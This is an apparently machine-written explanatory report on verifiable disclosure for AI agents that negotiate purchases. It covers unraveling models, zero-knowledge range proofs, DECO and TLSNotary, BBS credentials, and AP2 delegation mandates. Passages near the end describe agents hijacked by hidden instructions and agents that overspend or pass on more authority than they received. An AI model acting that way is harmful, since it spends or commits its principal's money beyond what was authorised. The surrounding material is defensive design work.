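Buyers can get more surplus by proving that their valuations lie in a set with gaps than by proving intervals. Suppose that buyers with valuations from 0.5 to 0.9 prove that range and pay 0.5, while the other buyers above 0.3 prove "between 0.3 and 0.5, or above 0.9" and pay 0.3. The seller has no reason to charge this second group more, because it earns 0.09 whether it sells to all of them at 0.3 or only to those above 0.9 at a price of 0.9. If everyone below 0.3 uses halving ranges as before, the buyer's average surplus is 0.18, compared with 0.167 for intervals alone. An agent can prove that its valuation is in a set with a gap by the same either-or method that shows a hidden digit is 0 or 1.

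*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) compares voluntary disclosure with information design, in which a sender commits to a rule for releasing information before learning its type. Under three assumptions, any pair of average payoffs that such a rule can achieve is also the approximate result of some equilibrium with rich evidence. The assumptions are that the sender never gains by fully revealing its type, that every message has a worst-case type that no type able to send the message would want to imitate, and that small changes in beliefs don't change the receiver's choices too much. Pricing by a single seller meets all three. In the example with valuations from 0 to 1, the buyer's surplus can be zero, or it can come arbitrarily close to 1/4, with the seller also getting about 1/4.

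The result needs many possible types, each fairly unlikely, so it does not apply to the simplest version of the press sale, where the firm has one of two equally likely limits. If the £46,000 firm could prove its limit, the dealer would sell at £46,000 instead of losing the sale, but the firm would gain nothing. Buyers as a group would do better if half of the £50,000 firms could pool with the £46,000 firms. The dealer would then gain £2,000 on average from the pool at either price, so it could charge £46,000. But every £50,000 firm would want to join the pool, and the dealer would go back to charging £50,000.

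Titova and Zhang (2025) show in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that, in a related model, randomness can remove this obstacle. In the case of the press, a trusted issuer would give a certificate to every £46,000 firm and to a randomly chosen half of the £50,000 firms. The remaining £50,000 firms could not join the pool because they would have no certificate. The issuer would still have to find out each firm's limit.

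The theory gives little guidance on which of the many equilibria agents would reach. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang consider senders with a very slight preference for telling the whole truth. In the pricing model, this preference leads to equilibria in which every worthwhile sale happens, but almost any division of the gains remains possible. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) proposes that a receiver should correctly interpret a message from a group of types that would all gain by sending it together. The paper assumes that all types want the same thing from the receiver, so it does not directly cover buyers, whose gains from a price depend on their valuations.

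Whoever designs the available messages may have more influence than any such rule. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggest that governments or intermediaries could steer buyers towards a good equilibrium by choosing those messages. For instance, if an issuer signs only price bands, the agent cannot prove the exact figure, but if the issuer signs a commitment to that figure, the agent can open it when the seller insists.

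### Does hiding the data stop unraveling?

Firms often have to show confidential information to a negotiating partner, who can exploit it if the deal fails. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) presents zero-knowledge proofs as a way to verify claims without such exposure. But a proof hides only the data, and the verifier can still draw conclusions about a firm's weaknesses from which statement its agent chose to prove.

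Unraveling can therefore proceed as it did with Grossman's boxes of apples. A buyer that sees a zero-knowledge proof that quality is "at least 3" assumes it is exactly 3, because a better seller would have proved a higher minimum.

Zero-knowledge proofs can even make unraveling more likely, because a seller that can prove its quality without revealing its documents can no longer cite confidentiality as a good reason to refuse. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical study of company disclosure, finds that unraveling fails only if disclosure is not worth the cost for some managers. In the earlier example with four qualities, a proof cost of 0.6 let sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent. If that cost came mostly from exposing trade secrets and a zero-knowledge proof cut it to 0.1, a quality-2 seller could prove its quality and keep 1.9, instead of the 1.5 it would get by staying silent.

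The proofs still protect everything the buyer cannot infer. A dealer might work out the firm's balance from the range its agent chose to prove, but would learn nothing about payments to suppliers or the names of customers. This addresses much of the worry about failed deals, because a competitor may value those details more than the balance.

Unraveling can also fail for reasons unrelated to cryptography, as with the buyer who could only accept or reject at a fixed price. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) describes a seller whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer purchases a bundle of a product and an add-on if expected quality is at least 3/4. If the seller earns nothing from the product alone, all sellers above 1/2 can sell the bundle by proving only that their quality is above 1/2, since their average quality is 3/4. Half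 of all sellers then sell it, compared with a quarter under full disclosure. The best seller already sells the bundle, so it again gains nothing by proving more.

If the product alone earns 0.6 times as much as the bundle, the plan that is best for sellers on average requires some sellers above 3/4 to sell it alone. They could reveal their quality and sell the bundle instead, so that plan fails, although a less profitable one still works.

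An agent can also avoid revealing anything through its choice of statement if agents of every type prove the same one. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the rules of a sale. A seller normally has to publish its rules so that buyers can trust them, but the rules may reveal its costs. With the paper's method, the seller commits to hidden rules and proves that the rules have the promised incentive properties, such as rewarding honest bids. Sellers with different costs can prove the same property, so the statement need not reveal a seller's costs.

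### Proofs that others can check

Economic models usually specify who sees each message, but a digital proof may reach others. Signed statements and Fiat–Shamir proofs are transferable, meaning outsiders can check them as easily as the dealer can, so the dealer could forward either to another dealer. A dealer who has such a proof can therefore prove something about the firm that the dealer could not prove before.

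In Ali, Lewis and Vasserman's model, two competing sellers stand at −1 and 1 on a line, and the buyer's position, equally likely to be anywhere between them, represents its taste. The buyer's total cost is the price plus its distance from the seller it buys from. Without evidence, both sellers charge 2, so a buyer at 0.9 has a total cost of 2.1. With simple evidence, this buyer reveals its position to the distant seller and nothing to the near one. The distant seller cuts its price to 0 to win the sale. The near seller knows only that buyers who reveal nothing to it are between 0.5 and 1, and it charges 1, so the buyer's total cost falls to 1.1. Averaged over all positions, simple evidence halves the total cost from 2.5 to 1.25.

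If the near seller obtains the proof sent to the distant one, it can charge the buyer 1.8 and still match the distant seller's offer. The buyer's total then rises to 1.9, and it loses most of its gain. The distant seller may have no reason to share the proof with a competitor, but a data broker that collects such proofs could sell them to both sellers.

A designated-verifier proof convinces only its intended recipient. Suppose the dealer's agent has a public key. The firm's agent proves the statement "the balance is at least £50,000, or I know the dealer's private key." The dealer knows it has not shared its private key, so it concludes that the balance is high enough. Another dealer cannot draw that conclusion, because the first dealer could have used its key to make the proof.

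An interactive proof can have a similar effect, since the verifier could have simulated the transcript alone. But if the verifier computes its challenge by hashing the prover's first message, the transcript becomes a transferable Fiat–Shamir proof. To prevent this, the verifier can commit to its challenge before it receives the message.

These methods have gaps. If the firm sends the bank's signature separately, another dealer can still see that the firm has an account there. To hide the account too, the agent has to prove inside the designated-verifier proof that it holds a valid signature. The dealer could also keep its private key in hardware that certifies the key is never used to forge proofs, which would give a third party reason to believe a forwarded proof. The dealer can also tell others what it learned, although without a transferable proof they have only its word.

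Transferability is sometimes useful. If the firm wants to show this dealer a competing offer, it needs one that an outsider can check. The competing dealer may prefer a designated-verifier proof so that the firm cannot use the quote to bargain elsewhere.

### Small chances of a false proof

In the economic models, a type outside a set can never prove that it belongs to the set, whereas cryptographic proofs have a small soundness error, which is the chance that a false claim passes. This error matters more when more of the senders are likely to cheat. Suppose 1,100 firms claim to have enough money, but only 11 do, and each of the others has a 1/11 chance of passing a single round of the toy version of Schnorr's protocol. The verifier accepts the 11 honest firms and about 99 dishonest ones, so about nine out of ten accepted proofs are false.

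Repetition solves this problem. New America's *Verification Without Information* explains that a prover might guess correctly once or twice, but enough successful rounds make the verifier statistically certain. In the toy version, a cheat has about a 1 in 19 million chance of passing seven independent rounds, so almost certainly none of the 1,089 dishonest firms would pass.

A proof sent as a single message needs a much smaller error, because a cheat can try repeatedly in private and send only a successful attempt. With an error of one in a trillion, a program making a million attempts a second would succeed after about twelve days on average. Real proofs use groups that make the error far too small for guessing to help, so the dealer has more reason to worry about a software bug or a stolen bank key.

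## Proving funds, records and outside offers

The range proof of the printing firm's balance required the bank to sign a commitment to that balance. If the bank doesn't offer this service, the firm's agent needs another source of evidence. Funds on a public ledger don't require a bank's signature, because anyone can read the balances. For money in an ordinary account, and for invoices and rival offers, the agent can try to turn what a website displays into evidence.

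### Coins on a public ledger

Bitcoin's ledger, or blockchain, lists how many coins each address holds without naming the owner. In the simplest case, an address belongs to a public key *y* = *g*^*x*, and whoever knows the private key *x* can spend the coins. An owner can prove control by moving the coins or by signing a message with *x*. In 2011 Mt. Gox, an exchange that held coins for its customers, moved more than 420,000 bitcoins in a single transaction to reassure them. According to *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015), the transfer exposed the exchange's addresses and the size of its business, and Mt. Gox never repeated it. The exchange later collapsed after losing over $450 million in customer assets.

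Provisions is a proof of reserves that hides both the addresses and the total:

1. The exchange takes a long list of public keys from the ledger, including its own keys and many that belong to strangers.
2. For each address, it makes a Pedersen commitment to the full balance if it is counting that address, and to zero if it is not.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that each hidden number is either zero or the full balance, and that it knows the private key wherever the number is the full balance.
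4. Anyone can multiply the commitments to get a commitment to the exchange's total.

If three addresses hold 30, 12 and 25 coins and the exchange has the keys to the first and third, it seals 30, 0 and 25 in separate commitments. Multiplying these gives a commitment to the total, 55. An observer cannot tell which addresses the exchange counted, and the exchange cannot count the second because it lacks the key. But it could also seal 0 for the third address and prove a total of 30. Dagher and colleagues therefore call the committed total a lower bound on the exchange's holdings, and they suggest that an exchange with a surplus could hide it by leaving an address out.

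An exchange also has to show that its coins cover what it owes customers, which requires a separate proof of liabilities. For an exchange with two million customers, the two proofs together took a few hours on one machine and filled almost 20 GB, mostly because of the proof of liabilities. A buyer with coins needs only the proof of assets. In the 2015 tests, that proof took no more than 20 minutes for a list of 500,000 addresses. The time grows in proportion to the list, so 1,000 addresses should take a few seconds. The method does not cover addresses that need several signatures, or those whose public key has not yet appeared on the ledger.

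Exchanges were slow to adopt such proofs. Dagher and colleagues report that Coinbase and Bitstamp relied on trusted auditors, while Kraken and OKCoin also let customers check that the auditor had counted their accounts. Kraken cited privacy as a reason for preferring an auditor to the cryptographic proofs then available, which revealed more than Provisions does. In September 2015, an association of American state bank supervisors proposed requiring exchanges to demonstrate solvency, preferably with cryptography.

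### Coins borrowed for the day

A private key can prove that a firm controls coins, but not that it owns them. A firm with no coins could borrow some, prove that it controls them and send them back. Each proof describes the ledger as of one block, which is a batch of transactions added to the ledger together, so the loan only has to last until that block. The coins may not even have to move, because a friend who keeps the key could help the firm compute the proof.

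Dagher and colleagues point out that requiring the firm to gather all its coins at a single address would not prevent it from using borrowed coins. The requirement is meant to put the lender's coins at risk, but the lender and borrower could secretly split the key to that address so that neither can spend without the other.

An auditor can catch exchanges that lend to one another if every exchange runs its proof on the same block and publishes a tag *w*^*x* for each key it counts, where *w* is another public number. The tag does not reveal the address, but the same key always produces the same tag, so the auditor would notice if two exchanges had counted the same coins. This catches only lenders that publish proofs of their own, so it would miss a rich friend who lends to a printing firm.

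Frequent proofs make borrowing coins more expensive. Dagher and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to coins that have stayed in one place for a long time. This would expose coins that arrived that morning, but not a friend's coins if the friend lends the firm only the use of a key. A loan puts the dealer at risk if it ends after the proof but before the firm has paid for the press.

### Why a web page convinces only its reader

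The printing firm keeps its £60,000 in a bank, and its agent can see the balance by logging in to the bank's website. A screenshot is easy to forge, so the agent would like to use the security of the connection to prove the balance.

Websites protect their connections with TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https". The bank's server presents a certificate for its domain name and signs a one-time public key. The server and the agent then derive the same secret keys. With each piece of data, the server sends a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. If anyone alters the data on the way, the tag no longer matches.

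The agent knows that a page with a valid tag came from the bank, because only the bank and the agent have the key and the agent did not write the page. The dealer cannot be sure, because the agent could have written a page showing a balance of £600,000 and computed a valid tag for it. The bank's signature would not reveal the forgery, since it covers only the opening handshake. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of TLSNotary, an open-source project that tackles this problem, notes that a client can easily produce fake transcripts in this way.

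A zero-knowledge proof alone does not show that a page is genuine. The agent could write a false page, encrypt it, and then prove that the encrypted page contains a balance above £50,000. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) starts with this flawed design and fixes it by withholding the MAC key from the agent until the agent can no longer change the page.

### Splitting the key

In DECO, the dealer's agent takes part in the firm's connection to the bank, although the bank sees only an ordinary customer.

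1. The bank's server picks a secret *s* and sends *g*^*s* with its signature. The firm's agent picks *p*, the dealer's agent picks *v*, and together they send the bank *g*^(*p*+*v*).
2. The bank raises this to the power *s* to get the session secret. The firm's agent can compute only *g*^(*sp*), and the dealer's agent only *g*^(*sv*). The product of the two is the bank's secret, but neither agent has both parts.
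3. The agents use secure multiparty computation (MPC), which lets parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, to turn the two parts into two shares of the MAC key.
4. They jointly compute the tag for the firm's request, and the firm's agent sends the request to the bank. The dealer's agent never sees the firm's password.
5. The bank replies with an encrypted page. The firm's agent passes the encrypted page to the dealer's agent, which only then hands over its share of the MAC key.
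6. The firm's agent reveals part of the page or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge.

With the earlier toy group and *s* = 3, *p* = 4 and *v* = 5, the agents send the bank 6, and the bank computes 9. The firm's agent gets 2 and the dealer's agent gets 16. Their product is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.

The order in step 5 prevents forgery because the firm's agent hands over the page before it learns the key. With GCM, a common encryption method, someone who knows the key can find a second key that decrypts the same encrypted page into different text. The firm's agent must therefore also commit to its own share of the key before it receives the other share.

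An honest server can display false information that a customer wrote. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who messages the bank's support desk with the text "balance: $5000" and then opens the list of sent messages. The bank's server returns that text, and the customer reveals only those characters. DECO therefore also requires the prover, here the customer, to show that the text sits where the bank puts account balances. Because the page may be long, the prover privately extracts the relevant piece and proves only a few facts about how it fits into the page.

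Zhang and colleagues tested DECO with one machine in Ohio and another in Oregon. After about 13 seconds of preparation, which the two sides could do beforehand, the handshake took 2.9 seconds and the request 2.5 seconds. Proving that a student was over 18 took another 3.7 seconds, and proving that a share price had passed a hidden threshold took 13 seconds. A proof about a minimum balance would probably fall in that range.

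### Notaries, proxies and secure hardware

TLSNotary is an older project with a similar aim. It grew out of the Bitcoin community in 2013, according to TLSNotary (2025), and its developers rebuilt it in 2022. Here too, the prover and a verifier share the session key and run the connection together.

The dealer's agent can act as the verifier itself. It then needs to trust only the bank and the software, because the firm's agent cannot forge a page without the dealer's share of the key. The transcript would prove little to other dealers, since the two agents could have forged it together. In this respect the transcript resembles a designated-verifier proof.

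If the dealer's agent is not online when the firm logs in, a notary can take its place. TLSNotary's *Introduction* explains that the notary signs commitments to the data and that the firm can later reveal different parts to different people. The notary does not see the page or learn which bank the firm uses, though it can see the time of the session and the length of the messages. A dishonest notary could hand its share of the key to the firm and sign a forged page. A verifier can guard against this by demanding signatures from several notaries, so that a forgery would require all of them to collude.

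By the project's own estimate, the joint computation uploads about 39 MB for a 1 KB request and a 100 KB reply, compared with 608 bytes for the range proof on a signed commitment. Run times depend heavily on the network. For the version that runs outside a browser, TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports 14.9 seconds on a cable connection and 4.0 seconds on fibre.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (April 2026) describes a faster option. The firm's agent holds all the session keys, but its encrypted traffic passes through the dealer's agent, which keeps a copy. Afterwards, the firm's agent proves in zero knowledge that its keys match the recorded handshake, so it cannot swap in another page. *Introducing Proxy Mode* warns that an attacker can fool the dealer's agent by diverting its connection with the bank to an impostor server. The dealer's agent also learns which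 bank the firm uses, and the bank might block requests from an unfamiliar address.

Keeping any part of a reply private makes it more work to prove. TLSNotary (2026) describes a shortcut for replies that the prover is willing to show in full, such as a bank balance. With the shortcut, the work needed to prove a reply stays the same however long the reply is, but hiding even one byte means doing the full amount of work. To prove that a balance is "at least £50,000" without showing it, the firm's agent has to use the slower method, get a hash commitment to the figure, and then prove the range with a separate zero-knowledge system.

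These tools are still at an early stage. PSE's *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation laboratory that develops the software, schedules the first production-ready release for the second half of 2026. It also lists support for TLS 1.3, the newer version of the protocol, as paused. Until the developers add it, the software cannot prove anything about a website that accepts only TLS 1.3. Zhang and colleagues designed DECO for both versions but built the handshake only for TLS 1.2.

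Town Crier replaces the joint computation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep a program and its data safe from the machine's operator. A program inside the TEE fetches the page and signs a statement about it. Zhang and colleagues say this takes about 0.6 seconds for a task like their share-price example, roughly 20 times faster than DECO. Both the dealer and the firm then have to trust the hardware, because an attacker who breaks into the TEE could forge statements and read the firm's bank password.

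All these methods can export data without the website's approval. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may break a site's terms of service and expose the user to civil claims. A company would want to check its bank's terms before letting an agent use these methods routinely.

### Records and rival offers

Each agent can use these tools to support the true claims it made at the start of the negotiation. The proofs show only what a server displayed at a certain time, which is often not enough to establish the whole claim.

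| Claim | What a proof can establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can pay £50,000 | The bank displayed a balance of at least £50,000 | The firm may have borrowed the money or spent it since |
| Another dealer offers an older press for £43,000 | That dealer's site displayed the price | The press may have been sold, or the price may exclude delivery |
| The dealer spent £41,000 on this press | Suppliers' sites displayed invoices for that sum | The dealer may have received refunds |
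| A rival has bid £44,000 | A marketplace displayed the bid | The bidder may be a friend of the dealer |

The agents should agree in advance which sites they will accept, because anyone can register a domain name, obtain a certificate and display an invoice for any amount. They should also agree which parts of a page the prover must reveal. Otherwise, the dealer's agent could show a bid of £44,000 and hide the line showing that it expired yesterday. DECO helps because the verifier specifies the request and the statement that the prover must prove.

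No choice of website prevents sham offers. The dealer could ask a friend to bid £48,000 on a reputable marketplace, which would accurately display the bid. Suppose the firm would otherwise have bought the press for £45,000, but because of the bid it either pays £48,500 or walks away. If it walks away, the friend withdraws and the dealer sells to the real rival for £44,000. The dealer gains £3,500 when the trick works and loses £1,000 when it fails, so the sham is profitable on average unless the firm walks away more than about 78% of the time.

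A deposit that the friend forfeits to the dealer would not change this, because the dealer could quietly give it back, so the penalty has to go to someone else. If the marketplace charged a 5% commission on £48,000 whenever a bidder withdrew, a failed trick would cost the dealer and the friend another £2,400, and the sham would be profitable only if the firm walked away less than about 51% of the time. Such penalties make sham offers less attractive but not impossible. Even a sincere rival offer gives only partial information about the dealer's reservation price.

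### "At least" and "at most"

Like Lipman's person with $20 who shows only $10, a firm that shows accounts adding up to £46,000 proves that it has at least that much. To prove that it has at most £46,000, it would need a proof of completeness, showing that every other account it has is empty, including accounts the dealer has never heard of. A better zero-knowledge proof would not help, because the missing information is about accounts outside the proof.

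Balance proofs can overstate even the minimum a firm holds. A firm with £30,000 could prove the balance of one account, transfer the money to another and prove that balance too, appearing to have £60,000. On a ledger, the dealer can insist that both proofs refer to the same block. With bank websites, the dealer's agent would have to ask for recent transactions too. Balances also leave out debts, so they put a minimum on the firm's cash but not on its net wealth.

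A buyer usually gains more from proving that it has "at most" a given sum. Such a proof might have saved the sale that the dealer lost by asking for £50,000. But proofs of "at least" have one advantage for the buyer, because they don't unravel as Grossman's apple labels do. A firm with £60,000 has no wish to prove that it has that much, so the dealer cannot conclude that a firm proving "at least £46,000" has only £46,000. The firm's agent should therefore prove only that the firm can cover its current offer, and send a new proof if it raises the offer.

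Sellers can prove their costs more easily, since the dealer can show that it spent at least £41,000 by adding up its payments. But a refund into an undisclosed account would lower the true cost, so the dealer cannot fully prove its net cost either.

### Money in escrow

After giving a proof of funds, the firm can still spend the money a minute later or show the same balance to five dealers. Escrow prevents this by having the firm transfer £46,000 to a third party, which pays the dealer if the sale goes through and otherwise returns the money after a deadline.

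The dealer then no longer has to worry about borrowed money, because the escrow pays out regardless of who owned it. The lender has to leave the £46,000 in place for as long as the escrow lasts, which costs about £44 a week at 5% interest. On a ledger, the firm could send coins to an address that releases them only when two of the firm, the dealer and an arbiter sign. The dealer can see the coins there without a zero-knowledge proof. The firm cannot withdraw them alone, but it has to trust the arbiter not to side with the dealer.

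Escrow shows that the money is available, but not that the firm intends to buy. If the firm gets everything back at the deadline, it can lock up £46,000 and still withdraw, losing only a little interest. For evidence of serious intent, the dealer can ask for a deposit that the firm loses if it withdraws. Escrow also doesn't prove an upper limit on what the firm can pay, because the firm can always add more money.

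The dealer can also see the amount in escrow. A firm that locks up £50,000 while offering £46,000 shows that it could pay more, so it should lock up only what it is offering. While the firm is comparing several presses, a proof of funds requires less money, since one balance can support offers to all the dealers. Escrow makes more sense once the firm has chosen a press and the dealer is about to turn other buyers away.

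## Proving identity, attributes and authority to negotiate

An agent can prove that an account holds £50,000 without having the right to spend it. An offer in the printing firm's name might come from a copy of its agent that a former employee kept, or from an agent that a stranger set up. Before the dealer turns other buyers away, its agent must check that a real business is behind the offer and has authorised the buying agent to sign. A credential, which is a set of facts that an issuer has signed, can show what kind of business it is. Proving the agent's authority requires a further signature from the firm itself.

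### An anonymous credential from issue to revocation

Suppose the company registry gives the firm a credential with five attributes: its name, registration number, trade, founding year and a secret number. With an ordinary signature, the agent would have to show the dealer all five so that the dealer could check the signature. An anonymous credential allows selective disclosure, so the agent can show the firm's trade and hide the rest. Two dealers who compare records also cannot tell whether they dealt with the same firm, unless the attributes they saw fit very few firms.

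The best-known way to build such credentials uses BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. The registry has a private key *x* and publishes one number *g*, plus a separate number *h* for each attribute.

1. To issue the credential, the registry combines the attributes *m* into *B* = *g* · *h*₁^*m*₁ · *h*₂^*m*₂ and so on. It picks a random *e* and uses its private key to find the number *A* for which *A*^(*x*+*e*) = *B*. The firm can supply its secret number inside a commitment, so the registry signs it without seeing it.
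2. The firm checks the signature (*A*, *e*) with the registry's public key and stores it with the attributes.
3. To show the credential, the firm's agent picks a random *r* and sends *A*′ = *A*^*r* and *B*′ = *B*^*r* / *A*′^*e*. If the signature is genuine, *B*′ = *A*′^*x*, and the dealer's agent checks this with the registry's public key. The firm's agent then reveals the attributes it has chosen and uses a longer version of Schnorr's protocol to prove that it knows the hidden ones.
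4. To revoke the credential, the registry publishes an update that prevents the firm from completing the proof.

In the earlier toy group, take *g* = 2, *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 4, with attributes 3 and 2. Their combination is 2 · 27 · 16 = 864, which leaves a remainder of 13. If *x* = 4 and *e* = 3, then *A* = 2, because *x* + *e* = 7 and 2^7 also leaves 13. With *r* = 3, the agent sends 8 and 2, which pass the check because 8^4 leaves 2. With *r* = 5, it sends 9 and 6, which also pass. The agent picks a new *r* each time, so these numbers do not link one showing to another.

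In the toy group, only someone who knows *x* can do this check, but real BBS signatures use groups in which anyone with the public key can do it. *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) studies a more efficient variant for cases where the issuer is also the verifier, such as a marketplace checking its own members.

In the usual group, a BBS signature is 80 bytes. Under the current draft standard, a proof is 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden attribute, so a proof that reveals one attribute out of five is 400 bytes. The computation should take milliseconds.

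When an agent combines a bank's proof of funds with a registry's proof of authority, the two credentials might belong to different firms. Documentation from Hyperledger, a group of open-source ledger projects, says the holder can solve this by putting the same secret number in all its credentials. The verifier then demands proof that the hidden numbers are equal.

Revocation is harder to reconcile with privacy. If the registry published the serial numbers of revoked credentials, the agent would have to show its own serial number, and dealers could use it to track the firm. In the Hyperledger design, the holder instead fetches a piece of data called a witness and uses it to prove that its credential is still valid without showing the serial number. This proof doesn't account for revocations since the registry's last update. The registry could also avoid revocation by issuing credentials that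 expire after a day, but the firm would then have to collect a new one every day.

### Proofs about ordinary credentials

Few issuers offer BBS signatures. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, attributes this partly to new cryptographic assumptions that would require issuers to change their systems. Issuers also often want to tie a credential to one device.

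Frigo and shelat's method requires no changes to the issuer's system. Many issuers already sign documents with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. The holder's phone can prove in zero knowledge that it has a document with a valid ECDSA signature and that the document contains the required fact. Proving both the signature check and the hash computation would be slow with general-purpose tools, so they designed a proof system for the task.

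eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, a catalogue entry on the resulting software, gives these figures:

- Proving a bare ECDSA signature takes about 60 ms.
- Proving a fact from a complete mobile identity document takes about 1.17 seconds on a phone.
- Checking the proof takes about 0.68 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro.
- The proof takes up about 300 KB and needs no secret setup.

The talk abstract *Privacy-preserving digital identity*, from a16z crypto, gives a faster time for the phone's part, under 700 ms. The proof is about 750 times the size of the BBS example, but neither would noticeably delay a negotiation over a press. The catalogue also lists the system as safe against quantum computers. That can be true only of the proof, since a quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signature it relies on.

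Google has released the software as open source. Many current systems use a simpler format, SD-JWT, in which the issuer signs a list of hashes and the holder reveals the data behind the ones it wants to show. Each hash includes random data, so nobody can guess the data behind it. But the signature is the same each time, so verifiers who share records can link a holder's presentations unless the holder uses a separately signed copy for each one.

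EU law gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer people and companies a digital identity wallet. Banks and some other private services have about a year longer to start accepting it. The specifications build on SD-JWT and mobile identity documents, both of which usually carry ECDSA signatures, so Frigo and shelat's proofs could make the wallets more private without new signatures from governments. The wallet would not help a British printing firm, which would need another issuer.

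### From the firm to its agent

A registry can verify a firm, but not whether a particular program represents it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes to close this gap by extending OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the systems behind "sign in with" buttons and requests to let an app read a calendar. The scheme uses three signed records, called tokens.

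1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a user ID token.
2. The user registers the agent, whose own ID token can describe its capabilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token that contains hashes of both ID tokens, states what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

A counterparty can then check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The hashes prevent someone from attaching the permission to a different agent.

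If a company's purchasing manager signs the delegation token, the dealer also needs to know that the manager may spend £50,000 of the firm's money. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking people and agents against the same up-to-date record of who may sign for an organisation. A long chain of delegation also creates a risk that an agent will pass on more authority than it received. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) describes tokens whose holders can narrow but not widen the permitted purposes, even if several holders collude.

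South and colleagues do not trust a language model to enforce instructions such as "don't share sensitive data", because their meaning depends on context. They suggest that a model translate the instructions into machine-readable rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. The system can also ask the user to approve unusual actions, though users who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

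### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies similar ideas to purchases. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, distinguishes open mandates, which set limits for a future purchase, from closed mandates, which approve a particular one. When the buyer is absent, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows them to the buyer.
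2. If the buyer approves, the trusted surface creates signed open mandates that contain the agent's public key.
3. The agent finds a purchase, and the merchant signs the items and the price.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that purchase.
5. The merchant checks a checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The buyer's payment provider and the merchant's payment processor check a payment mandate, which covers the money.

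The open mandate can be based on a credential from an issuer such as the buyer's bank. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the company that provides the agent can also sign the mandate, but the merchant then has to trust that the company asked the buyer.

| What the counterparty can check | Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Mandates (AP2 v0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the agent | The user's ID token | A user credential, or the agent provider's word |
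| Which agent may act | The agent's ID token | The agent's public key in the open mandate |
| What it may sign | The scope that the user wrote | Permitted merchants, items and ways to pay |
| Until when | An expiry time or a revocation address | An expiry time and permitted payment dates |
| Up to what sum | A spending limit, if the user sets one | A price range, and a total budget for repeated payments |

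A limit on each purchase does not stop an agent from making several. With a £50,000 mandate, the firm's agent could agree to buy two presses, leaving one dealer unpaid. *AIP* (2026), another design for delegation tokens, states that its budget limits only each token, so other software has to add up the spending. AP2 forbids an agent to present a second mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first. But AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker, because it assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from taking over a language model. Enforcing a rule for agents therefore requires ordinary code to guard the agent's key. The design in *Provable Authority* goes further by setting aside part of the budget before it issues a single-use credential.

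None of this is a settled standard yet. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and Mastercard contributed a framework for recording what users have approved (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). Version 0.2 of AP2 is still a pre-release (The Paypers, *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*). OpenAI and Stripe have a rival checkout protocol, Visa has a way to authenticate agents, and PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Companies are going ahead without a standard, and Visa announced live purchases by agents in July (Birch, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, 2026).

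### The mandate ceiling

If a mandate authorises an agent to pay up to £10,000, a seller who reads it learns that a price of £9,999 would be acceptable to the agent. In the case of the press, suppose the dealer would accept £44,000 and thinks any limit from £44,000 to £52,000 is equally likely. Its best fixed price is £48,000. If the firm's agent proves its authority with a mandate for up to £50,000, the dealer can ask for £50,000 instead, so proving authority costs the firm £2,000. (Whether the ceiling is also the most the firm would ever pay is a separate matter.)

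AP2 partly avoids this problem. The merchant sees the limits in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, which cover merchants and items but not prices. The maximum price is in the payment mandate, and the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* shows a $200 maximum in plain text for a $199 purchase. Selective disclosure cannot hide the maximum, because whoever checks the payment has to compare it with the price.

The merchant may still see the buyer's price ceiling, because AP2 allows a merchant to process its own payments. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds AP2 to a protocol for online shopping, the payment mandate also passes through the merchant on its way to the payment processor. SD-JWTs are signed but not encrypted, so the merchant could read the ceiling unless another layer encrypts it. The merchant has already signed a price by that stage, which limits the damage, but it could reject the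 order and quote a higher price, or remember the ceiling for next time. A dealer in a long negotiation would also want proof of authority before agreeing on a price, when revealing the ceiling does the most harm.

The firm could give the dealer less information by raising the mandate's ceiling to £100,000, but a faulty or hijacked agent could then spend more of the firm's money.

### Proving that an offer is within the mandate

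A zero-knowledge proof lets a buyer set a tight spending limit for its agent and hide that limit from the seller. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes that an agent use such a proof to show it has a signed mandate whose limit covers the purchase.

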